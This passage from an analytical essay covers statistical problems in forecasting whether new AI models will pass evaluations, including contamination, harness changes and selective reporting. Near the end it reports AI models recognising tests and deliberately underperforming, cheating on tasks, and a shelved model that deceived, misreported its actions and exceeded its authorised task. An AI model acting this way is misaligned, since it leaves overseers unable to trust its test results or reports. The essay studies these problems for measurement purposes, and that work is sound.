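One pass after a 10% forecast is not a strong reason to reject a rule. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in three of ten attempts as well, and under Laplace's rule its chance of passing was only 2/11, even after counting Mythos Preview. The rule's probability for both passes was 1/10 × 2/11, or 1.8%.

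Knowing how many steps earlier models completed would have helped the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. A forecaster who knew that the best earlier model averaged half the steps would have had reason to give a probability above 10%, though probably not near 100%, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also exceeded the trends that AISI had fitted to earlier models.

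### New training methods

When models improve steadily, a forecaster can give old results less weight or fit a trend. A new training method can make new models differ from earlier ones more abruptly. Epoch AI finds that progress on its index sped up at roughly the time when reasoning models appeared and leading developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts. The timing does not prove that these methods caused the acceleration. But if they did, models trained without them belong to a different group, and a record of 50 models may contain only a handful that are relevant to predicting the next one.

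Further training can also change a model that keeps its name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the cyber range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier checkpoint. This difference is weak evidence by itself. If both checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The results on a second range, Cooling Tower, are stronger evidence. The earlier checkpoint could not complete it, while the later one did in three of ten attempts.

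AISI's results give little support for assuming that models remain exchangeable on a skill nobody trained them for. The Decoder reports that AISI thinks the ability to carry out cyberattacks increasingly emerges from general gains in autonomy and programming, without explicit training.

Developers also train for particular evaluations. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, note that evaluation results influence what developers improve. This makes earlier models' poor results on a prominent evaluation harder to interpret. Ten failures suggest that the evaluation is hard, but they may also lead developers to work on it, and the eleventh model could be the first one trained for it.

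It would be better to adjust for differences in training directly, for example by comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing power, but the public data rarely allow this. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 selected systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026. Costa wanted to relate compute to the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Only seven of the 62 systems had both figures, and none of the seven was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The sample is not a complete list of models, but seven is very few for separating the effect of compute from that of better data or a new method.

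### Items that the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when items from an evaluation, or their answers, get into a model's training data. Suppose the model saw a share c of the items, solves those at rate s and solves the others at rate u. Its expected score is

cs + (1 − c)u

If a model solves 40% of unseen items and 90% of items it was trained on, training on a fifth of the evaluation's items raises its expected score from 40% to 50%. On a 43-item evaluation with a pass mark of 22, its chance of passing rises from about 9% to about 50%, even though it is no better at solving new problems.

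Exposure also tends to increase with time, because models trained before an evaluation was published can't have seen the published version, while later models may all have seen it. Contamination can therefore produce the same pattern as real progress, in which earlier models fail and later ones pass. A forecast for the next model on the same items may still be accurate, because that model will probably have seen them too, but it would be too high for new items of the same difficulty.

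A tester can look for contamination by comparing a model's score on the published items with its score on equally hard items that it cannot have seen. Small sets make this comparison too noisy. With 43 items in each set, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of almost 11 points, so the 10-point effect in the example could not be distinguished from chance. With 200 items in each set, the standard error is 5 points and the effect is barely detectable.

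OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, found that leading models had seen some of the evaluation's problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in total, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the evaluation.

The two faults make each other worse. A model that works out its own correct repair may fail a flawed test that a model remembering the original repair can pass. Near the top of the scale, further gains may therefore come as much from memory as from programming skill. OpenAI concluded that the evaluation was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. A forecaster could still use the old results to predict the next published score, as long as the testers keep the same items, but this would not be a forecast of how well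 the model will program.

Such problems are much easier to handle when they are dated. Costa's audit lists contamination findings, corrections and changes of method as separate dated events alongside the scores. A forecaster can then divide the record at the date of a correction instead of treating all the results as one series.

### Ten models with the information of three

Models from one developer often share training data, methods and sometimes a common base model. If they tend to pass or fail together, we learn less about models in general from each additional one. We can calculate how much less when the record consists of groups of equal size.

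Let each model's result have variance v, and let any two results from the same group have correlation r. Results from different groups are uncorrelated.

1. The total number of passes in a group of m models has variance mv + m(m − 1)rv. The second term comes from the pairs within the group.
2. With n models in n/m groups, the variance of the overall pass rate is (v/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r).
3. If all the results were uncorrelated, a record of N models would give a variance of v/N. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective sample size:

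n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

If ten models come from two developers, five from each, and results from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 10/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 3.3. Adding more models from these developers helps little, because the effective size stays below 4 however many are added. One model from each of four unrelated developers would give an effective size of 4.

As a rough correction, we can divide the passes and failures by the same factor, here 3, before applying an updating rule. Laplace's rule then gives 19% instead of 8% after ten failures, and 37.5% instead of 33% after three passes in ten. The correction is larger after ten failures because the uncorrected forecast has moved further from the starting estimate. The eight failures on The Last Ones also came from two groups of equal size. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they count as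 3.2 results, and Laplace's forecast for the next model rises from 10% to 19%.

Choosing r is the difficult part. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite an analysis of Epoch AI's index by Burnham (2025), which reduced models' scores to general capability plus a remainder specific to the developer. This is some evidence that r is above zero for models from the same developer, but it doesn't show how large r is. For variants of the same model, r is probably close to 1. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one setting of each model in their data because otherwise they could have predicted one variant almost directly from another.

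For groups of unequal size, the formula becomes

n²/(n + r × the sum of m(m − 1) over all groups)

When r = 1, this equals 1 divided by the sum of the groups' squared shares. Costa applied that calculation to the sources of 71 quantitative AI measurements. One METR programme produced 52 of them, and the 71 were equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented sources. Setting r to 1 is extreme because it treats all 52 METR results as repeats of one observation. They measure different models, so they contain much more information about how the models compare than a single observation would. But if METR's tasks were unrepresentative, all 52 results could be wrong in the same direction.

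Correlation within groups makes the record less informative about a model from a new developer, but more informative about the next model from a developer already in the record. A single effective sample size cannot represent both effects.

### Pooling results from different developers

Suppose three of developer X's four earlier models passed and none of developer Y's six did. If all ten models were exchangeable, the chance that all three passes would be X's is 4/120, or 1 in 30. The forecaster may therefore judge the models partially exchangeable, meaning that they are exchangeable within each developer but not across the two. Fortini and Petrone consider partial exchangeability a natural judgement for data from several related experiments.

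De Finetti's theorem has a version for this case. If both sequences could continue forever, each developer has its own unknown pass rate, p for X and q for Y, and the forecaster has a joint prior over the two. The probability of these ten results is then the average, over that prior, of

p³(1 − p) × (1 − q)⁶

The joint prior determines how much X's results affect the forecast for Y. If it requires p and q to be equal, all ten results form a single record, and Laplace's rule gives the next model from either developer a 4/12 chance. If the two rates are independent and each has a uniform prior, X's next model has a 4/6 chance and Y's has a 1/8 chance. Neither assumption seems right. The developers probably differ, but they hire similar people and use similar methods, so a result from one should somewhat affect the forecast for the other.

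A hierarchical model allows for this by treating the developers' pass rates as draws from a common distribution. We can use a Beta distribution with unknown mean M and concentration 5, and a uniform prior over M.

1. If M were known, each developer's own prior would count as five imaginary models, 5M of which passed. X's next model would pass with probability (3 + 5M)/9, and Y's with probability 5M/11.
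2. The ten results provide evidence about M. Each possible value gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts three passes in four from one developer and none in six from the other. The average of M falls from 50% to 35%.
3. Putting 35% into the formulas gives X about 53% and Y about 16%.

| Method | X's next model | Y's next model | First model from a new developer |
|---|---|---|---|
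| Full pooling | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Separate records | 67% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Hierarchical, concentration 5 | 53% | 16% | 35% |

The last column shows another weakness of keeping separate records. A new developer has no record, so the forecast goes back to 50%, regardless of the ten earlier results. In the hierarchical model, the forecast for a new developer is the average of M.

The concentration of 5 is an assumption. A very high concentration would mean that developers hardly differ, and both forecasts would approach 33%. With a concentration of 2, the forecasts are 62% for X and 9% for Y. Y's forecast is then lower than the 12.5% that Laplace's rule gives from Y's record alone, because Laplace's rule pulls the forecast towards 50% while the hierarchical model pulls it towards the average developer. Two developers provide very little evidence about the right concentration. The record is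 only about four times as probable with a concentration of 5 as with full pooling. Results from the same developers on other evaluations would be a better guide.

A more serious problem with this example is that the three passes were the last three results, so X built all of the last three models, and Y's six were among the first seven. X may be the better developer, or any competent developer might have passed at that later date. The hierarchical model doesn't include dates, so it attributes the whole difference to the developers. If the date explains the difference, 16% is much too low for Y's next model, which will be newer than all ten. We can't tell which explanation is right from the existing results, but a result from one new Y model would help a great deal.

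AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows how to account for both a model's release date and whether it is open-weight or closed. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released in November 2025. On shorter cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability.

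For GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, pooling the eight early failures with the passes of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 gives a forecast of 3/12, or 25%. A forecaster who expected an open-weight model to resemble closed models from four to ten months earlier would have given a lower probability, because no closed model from those months had finished. GLM-5.2 then stalled after about a third of the steps on average. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July, also performed significantly below the newest leading models on this range. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks, so open-weight models were improving too.

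The lag may change. AISI measured it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026, and warns that the latest figure doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Developers often release a new model as the successor to a particular earlier one and say it is better. Reliability engineers face the same situation when new software replaces a system with a long history of safe use. In *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one*, Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) combine the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new system is better. Their method is conservative, so its conclusion does not depend on unchecked favourable assumptions.

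Our confidence that the new model is at least as reliable as the old one matters as much as the old model's record. For example, suppose the old model completed 1,000 runs without a harmful error. Under a uniform prior, we can be 95% sure that its error rate is below 0.3%. Suppose we are also 90% sure that the new model is at least as reliable. If both beliefs are true, the new model's error rate is also below 0.3%. The two beliefs might never be false together, so the probability that both are true could be as low as 100% − 5% − 10% = 85%.

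More runs of the old model can remove the 5% but not the 10%. Even after a million runs without an error, the guaranteed confidence in the new model stays at 90%, because the old runs contain no evidence about what its developer changed. If the new model is worse, the old runs also don't limit how much worse it could be.

Testing the new model itself can reduce that doubt. Suppose its error rate is either 0.1% or, with a probability of 10%, some higher figure. If the higher figure is 5%, 100 runs without an error reduce its probability from 10% to less than 0.1%. If the higher figure is 1%, the same runs reduce its probability only to 4.3%. A short test is therefore good at ruling out a large increase in the error rate, but it can easily miss a small one.

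A newer version number is not enough evidence either. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the Capabilities Index and GPT-5.1, released three months later, scores 149.8. The uncertainty in each score is several points, so the scores do not show whether GPT-5.1 is worse than GPT-5 or at least as good. Even when the average clearly rises, a newer model could fail five of the 30 items its predecessor solved and still reach 35 of 43 by solving ten others. A model that is better at programming may also be less reliable at refusing harmful requests, so "better" has to refer to the result being forecast.

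Within those limits, a close predecessor's result can be a much better guide than a count of passes and failures across all earlier models. AISI's Zero Energy range is a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 completed runs in December 2026. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. From one pass and one failure, Laplace's rule gives the next model a 50% chance of passing. A forecaster who thought GPT-6.2 Astra was at least as good as GPT-6 Astra would have given it a far higher chance, and it succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

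AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A flaw in the range may partly explain why the prediction was wrong. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the attacking model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI plans to correct this in the next version. The 23 successes are therefore good evidence of how a successor would perform on the old range, but weaker evidence of how any model would perform on the corrected one.

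## When the evaluation is presented differently

On the same day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover by playing. The model and games were the same, but the foundation that runs the evaluation used two different harnesses. With a pass mark of 65%, Astra would have failed with one harness and passed with the other. A forecaster who records a result under the model's name alone, without the harness and the rest of the configuration, loses information that can determine the next forecast.

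### Two harnesses for the same games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations (compaction).

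| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, 62.7% at maximum and 99.9% at high. At maximum effort on both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. Changing the effort level made a difference of up to 45 points on the Standard harness but only about 3 on the Provider Adapter, so a forecaster can't assume that effort has the same effect on both. More effort didn't always help. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, though some of that may be chance, since ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

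OpenAI had already found the likely mechanism with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but in ARC Prize's own runs, Astra gained even more from the same two features.

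A forecaster comparing Astra with earlier models should use its Standard score of 62.7%, because those models took the evaluation on that harness. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. Astra's 62.7% is still a very large improvement over Sol's score. For Claude Opus 5, a closer comparison is Astra's Standard score at high effort, which was 54.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testers had time to run that model only at high effort, where it scored 30.2%. However, the two developers' "high" settings may not mean the same amount of reasoning.

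A harness used for every model doesn't necessarily suit them all equally. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it may disadvantage them more than other developers' models. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that standardised settings keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different forecasts. Predicting a place on the Standard leaderboard requires Standard results, while predicting how well a product will work for customers requires results with the settings they will have.

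Published results can also omit the harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in a single ARC-AGI-3 column with no harness label. Seven of the column's 19 scores from July to November 2026 are above 65%, so Laplace's rule gives the next model an 8/21 chance (38%) of passing that mark. If we replace GPT-6's score with its Standard result, which is below 65%, the forecast drops to 7/21 (33%). Other high scores in the column might change too, and a forecaster who has only this table can't tell which.

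### Prompts, tools and attempts

Most differences in presentation are smaller. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a 2024 paper that found random variation in a model's answers can move a score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and a change of harness can move it by more than 5. Even 5 points matter near a pass mark. If a model must get at least 22 of 43 items right to pass, raising its true success rate from 50% to 55% raises its chance of passing from 50% to about 75%.

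The wording of the questions can also affect the results. Costa cites evidence that results on behavioural tests change with the order of the questions, the reasoning mode, the persona that the tester gives the model, and the earlier conversation. When another AI model does the scoring, replacing that judge can change the scores of a fixed set of answers. These conditions can all change without a new version of the evaluation, so its name may stay the same.

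Tools can change what a model has to do. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For one maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, added combat rules, modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize, whose human testers had no code interpreter, treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It keeps extra tools off by default and declares any exception.

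A harness can also help on some items and not on others. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. A forecaster who measured the harness's benefit on the familiar game and assumed the same benefit on every item would greatly overestimate the score on the unfamiliar game.

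When one success is enough to pass, more attempts raise the chance of passing. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten, and a 64% chance in twenty. If earlier models got ten attempts and the next one gets twenty, a prediction based on the earlier results will be too low. A larger token budget can have the same effect. AISI, for example, limited two older models to a tenth of the budget it later used on its network range.

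### Corrected items and different scoring rules

Sometimes the items themselves change. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but scores on both versions still appear under the same name.

Suppose an earlier model solved 24 of 50 problems, and the maintainers then removed seven and left the rest unchanged. The model solved between 17 and 24 of the remaining 43, so it could be on either side of a pass mark of 22. The maintainers can get the exact score from item-by-item results without rerunning the model. They can also rescore stored answers if they corrected an answer key, but if they rewrote a problem, they have to test the model again.

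Wrong answer keys also lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, because a model can lose points only on problems it would have solved. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that can solve 90% of the problems scores about 81%, and one that can solve 10% scores about 9%. Adding the same number of points to every old score would therefore be a poor correction.

Forecasts can also be wrong when results come from different sets of items in the same evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the semi-private games used for the leaderboard, even though ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects lower scores on them. An average difference in difficulty may not apply to the model a forecaster is interested in.

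The scoring rule can change a result even when every answer is the same. In June 2026 METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, depending on how it counted cheating. For example, a model might make 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 70% if the cheated attempts count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 62.5% if they are left out. With a 60% pass mark, the model fails only if the cheated attempts count as failures.

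The effect on a time horizon can be much larger. Suppose the success rate drops by 10 points each time the task length doubles, and counting cheated attempts as successes adds 20 points at every length. The horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, then doubles twice and becomes four times as long. A forecaster should therefore specify how cheating will be scored, as well as the pass mark, before the new result comes in.

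### When the model recognises the test

Even when testers hold all of these settings fixed, two models can respond to the same test differently because one recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. A model that has it may behave more carefully than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. If an older model treated the same items as ordinary work, a forecaster who knows about this difference can't treat the two models' results as exchangeable.

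Evaluation awareness can change quickly during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described an experimental training run in which it rose from 2% to 20.6%. Two checkpoints saved far apart in such a run could differ in evaluation awareness as much as two unrelated models.

We can estimate what a rise of this size might do to a score. Suppose a model behaves safely in 60% of trials when it doesn't recognise the test, and always when it does. With awareness at 2%, it behaves safely in 60.8% of trials. At 20.6%, the share is

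0.206 × 100% + 0.794 × 60% = 68.2%

The score has risen by 7.4 points, although the model behaved no better in the trials it believed were real. This example makes the extreme assumption that the model always behaves safely when it recognises a test, so the rise is close to the largest that these rates could cause. If awareness instead leads the model to hide an ability, the measured ability falls.

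If the next model will be about as aware of being tested as the latest ones, their scores may still be a good guide to its score on the same test, but they are a worse guide to its behaviour outside the test. If awareness is still rising, the forecast of the test score also needs an adjustment, and the number of earlier passes isn't enough to work it out.

### A record from two harnesses

The effect on Laplace's rule is easiest to see when the models are equally able. Suppose ten such models have taken an evaluation, five on an old harness and five on a new one. Each model has a 20% chance of passing on the old harness and a 60% chance on the new one. An eleventh, equally able model will use the new harness.

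On average, one of the five models tested on the old harness passes, and three of the five tested on the new one pass. The full record then has four passes and six failures, so Laplace's rule gives the eleventh model a 5/12 chance of passing, or 42%, when the true chance is 60%. With only the five results from the new harness, the rule gives 4/7, or 57%.

More results of the same kind don't correct the forecast. If the record grows to 1,000 models, still half from each harness, the forecast for the next one settles at 40%. In general, if a share h of the record comes from a harness that lowers the pass rate by d, the forecast is too low by h × d (here, 0.5 × 40 = 20 points). The forecaster will also be far more confident in the wrong forecast, because a thousand results look like strong evidence.

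She should sometimes keep the old results, because five models are a very small record. We can compare the two forecasts by their squared distance from the true 60%, averaged over all the records that chance could produce. This error is 0.048 with all ten results and 0.025 with only the five new ones, so discarding the old results roughly halves it. But if the old harness had lowered the pass rate by less than about 18 points, keeping the old results would have given the smaller error.

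A forecaster may not be able to detect a change of harness from the pass/fail record alone. If four of ten models passed, and five of the ten were tested on the old harness, those five would have one pass or none about 26% of the time even if the harness made no difference. The forecaster usually has to learn about the change from the testers' notes.

### Making old and new results comparable

The most direct remedy is to test the old models again under the new configuration. This may cost little for short evaluations, but ARC Prize reports costs from about $17,000 to $50,000 for each of the 12 runs of Astra in the table. At $17,000 each, rerunning ten models would cost $170,000, and ARC Prize's testing policy sets a cap of $10,000 a run. According to the policy, testing through outside companies' systems may also gradually leak the semi-private games. A developer may have withdrawn the old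 model, or never have built the features that the new harness uses. Rerunning the models also doesn't remove differences in evaluation awareness, because these are differences between the models themselves.

It takes less testing to run a few models on both versions and use their scores to convert the others, which is called linking. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how this can go wrong. Sol gained 25 points from retained reasoning and compaction, which multiplied its odds by about four if we treat the score as a probability. Adding 25 points to Astra's 62.7% gives a prediction of 88% on the Provider Adapter, and multiplying its odds by four gives 87%. Astra scored 98.6% at the same effort. Sol's two scores were for the public games, which may account for some of the error. Both conversions would have correctly predicted that Astra would pass 65%, but wrongly predicted that it would fall short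 of 95%.

When several models have been tested on both versions of an evaluation, the forecaster can fit a line instead of assuming a fixed gain. Costa did this for two versions of METR's time-horizon measurements, using the seven systems tested on both. On a logarithmic scale the slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A model whose horizon was four times another's on the old version would have a horizon about 5.3 times as long on the new version. Across the interval, that ratio ranges from 4.1 to 6.9, so someone predicting a new model from old horizons has to widen her forecast accordingly.

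The choice of scale can matter too. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 1.31 in percentages but 0.98 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). A slope of 1 would let a forecaster convert scores by adding a constant. Six or seven systems are too few to settle such questions. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, which could be as much work as rerunning all the earlier systems, and recommends choosing them from across the old range of scores.

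The third option is to keep all the results and put the configuration into the forecast. Stanford AIMS's practice of counting each configuration as a separate subject preserves the necessary labels. The forecaster then needs an assumption about how the configurations are related, for example that the odds of passing on the new harness are k times those on the old one:

new odds = k × old odds

In the ten-model example, one of five models passed on the old harness and three of five passed on the new one. The odds of passing are 0.25 and 1.5, so k is 6. A forecaster who knows k and has a uniform prior over the pass rate on the new harness should give the next model a 57% chance of passing there. She would make the same forecast from the five new results alone, but including the old results reduces the standard deviation of her estimate of the pass rate from 17.5 to 14.7 percentage points. Pooling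 all ten results without adjusting for the harness would lower her forecast to 42%.

The improvement depends on knowing k. If she wrongly assumes k is 2, her forecast falls to 48%, and she would have done better to ignore the old harness. She could estimate k from models tested on both harnesses, or from other evaluations with the same change, and average her forecast over the plausible values.

Rerunning a single earlier model is sometimes the most useful test to add. Suppose that in the record of seven failures followed by three passes, the testers had changed the harness just before the eighth model. Under Laplace's rule, the three results from the new harness alone give the next model a 4/5 chance of passing, but the record doesn't show whether the harness or the models improved. Testing the seventh model again on the new harness would help. If it passes, the old harness probably caused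 its earlier failure, and the other old failures are weak evidence of how models do on the new one. If it fails again, improvement in the models becomes the more likely explanation.

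## When models, results or questions have been selected

Even when every model took the same evaluation on the same harness, a record can mislead if a result's chance of entering it depends on how the test turned out. Developers may publish good results and withhold bad ones, release the best of several variants, or hold back a model that fails. Evaluation designers may keep only the items that earlier models got wrong. We can usually tell which way each practice biases the record, but the size of the bias depends on numbers that the record doesn't contain.

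### Failures that nobody publishes

Suppose 100 models take an evaluation and 50 pass. Their developers publish every pass but only 40% of the failures. The public record then shows 50 passes and 20 failures, a pass rate of 71%. In general, if developers publish every pass and a share r of the failures, a true pass rate of p appears as

p/(p + r(1 − p))

With r = 0.4, a true rate of 10% appears as 22%, and a true rate of 90% appears as 96%. Adding more models doesn't remove this bias, as with the record from two harnesses.

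The bias reverses when passing is a bad result, as on a test of dangerous abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns about developers who publish results only for models with safeguards. Such models look less dangerous than they might be once users get around the safeguards.

*GardenBench* (2026) cites two studies for the claim that developers often publish their evaluations selectively. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' scores may be optimistic compared with independent tests, and about half of the scores in their data come from the model's developer. Costa argues that forecasters can't treat missing data on training compute as random, because disclosure varies with the developer and the date. These sources give good reason to expect a bias, but they don't give a value for r.

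### The best of several variants

If a developer tests five independent variants, each with a 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But variants of one model are rarely independent. If all five always passed or failed together, the chance would stay at 30%. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimates that 27 related variants inflate the best score about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the related variants' scores correlate.

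In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. A developer could see the private scores and then publish only its favourite variant.

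To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the identical copies' error ranges overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise. Arena also said that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* reports a further reply on X, in which Arena said that developers can't choose which score to disclose, since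 only the released model's score appears. But a developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

Arena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in its summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in its main text. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena objected that they depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants differ. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

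We can check this by assuming that the variants are equally good, so the whole gain is luck. The best of 50 would score about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, so Arena's 11 points imply a standard error of about 5 points. The Aya-Vision-8B copies had standard errors of about 11 points, and with that much noise the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 21 points. The gain is therefore probably well below 100 points unless the variants really differ. If they do, picking the best one is partly a genuine improvement, as Arena points out.

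Votes collected after the release are not inflated by lucky selection, because they did not influence which variant the developer chose. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants privately. The site marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. But if the old votes stay in the average, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would still leave 60% of the inflation.

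A developer can also choose a different variant of a model for each evaluation. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team did this and that the results were "fudged a little bit". There may then be no single model that matches all the published scores.

How much selective reporting harms a forecast depends on whether the next result will be selected the same way. If developers will again report the best of five variants, their past scores, though inflated, are the right guide to the next reported score. But those scores would make the forecast too high for a model that gets only one try.

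### The luck of the leader

The top score on a leaderboard is biased upward even if every developer submits one model and publishes every score, because the leader is usually both good and lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the bias by drawing random sets of items from the evaluation, with repeats allowed, and ranking the models again on each set. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 items at a time from the 500. They then averaged how much higher each set's winner scored on that set than on the full evaluation. This average, scaled down to allow for the smaller set, estimates how much of the real leader's score is due to luck.

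Two of the 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified shared the top score of 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that selecting the highest score overstated the leaders' performance by 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 evaluations, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. In a test that ranked models on half the items and scored them on the other half, correcting for this excess reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

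This matters when a new model must beat the leader to pass. Suppose a new model has the same true solve rate as the two leaders, 78.3%. If its luck is independent of theirs, it has only about a 30% chance of solving more of the 500 items than they did.

### Models that never came out

If a developer releases only the models that pass, the formula for published failures applies with r = 0. Every true pass rate above zero then appears as 100%, so the record of released models cannot help predict whether the next candidate will pass.

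In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations.

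Suppose a forecaster knew that OpenAI released only models that met its bar, and she had seen ten releases. All ten would have met the bar whether OpenAI had tested ten candidates or thirty, so she should have kept her earlier probability that GPT-6.1 Astra would meet it, which is 50% under a uniform prior. Laplace's rule would have raised that to 11/12, or 92%, by counting the ten releases as successes. That figure would also be wrong for the next released model, which would be certain to have met the bar.

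She would have had no warning from progress in other respects either. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

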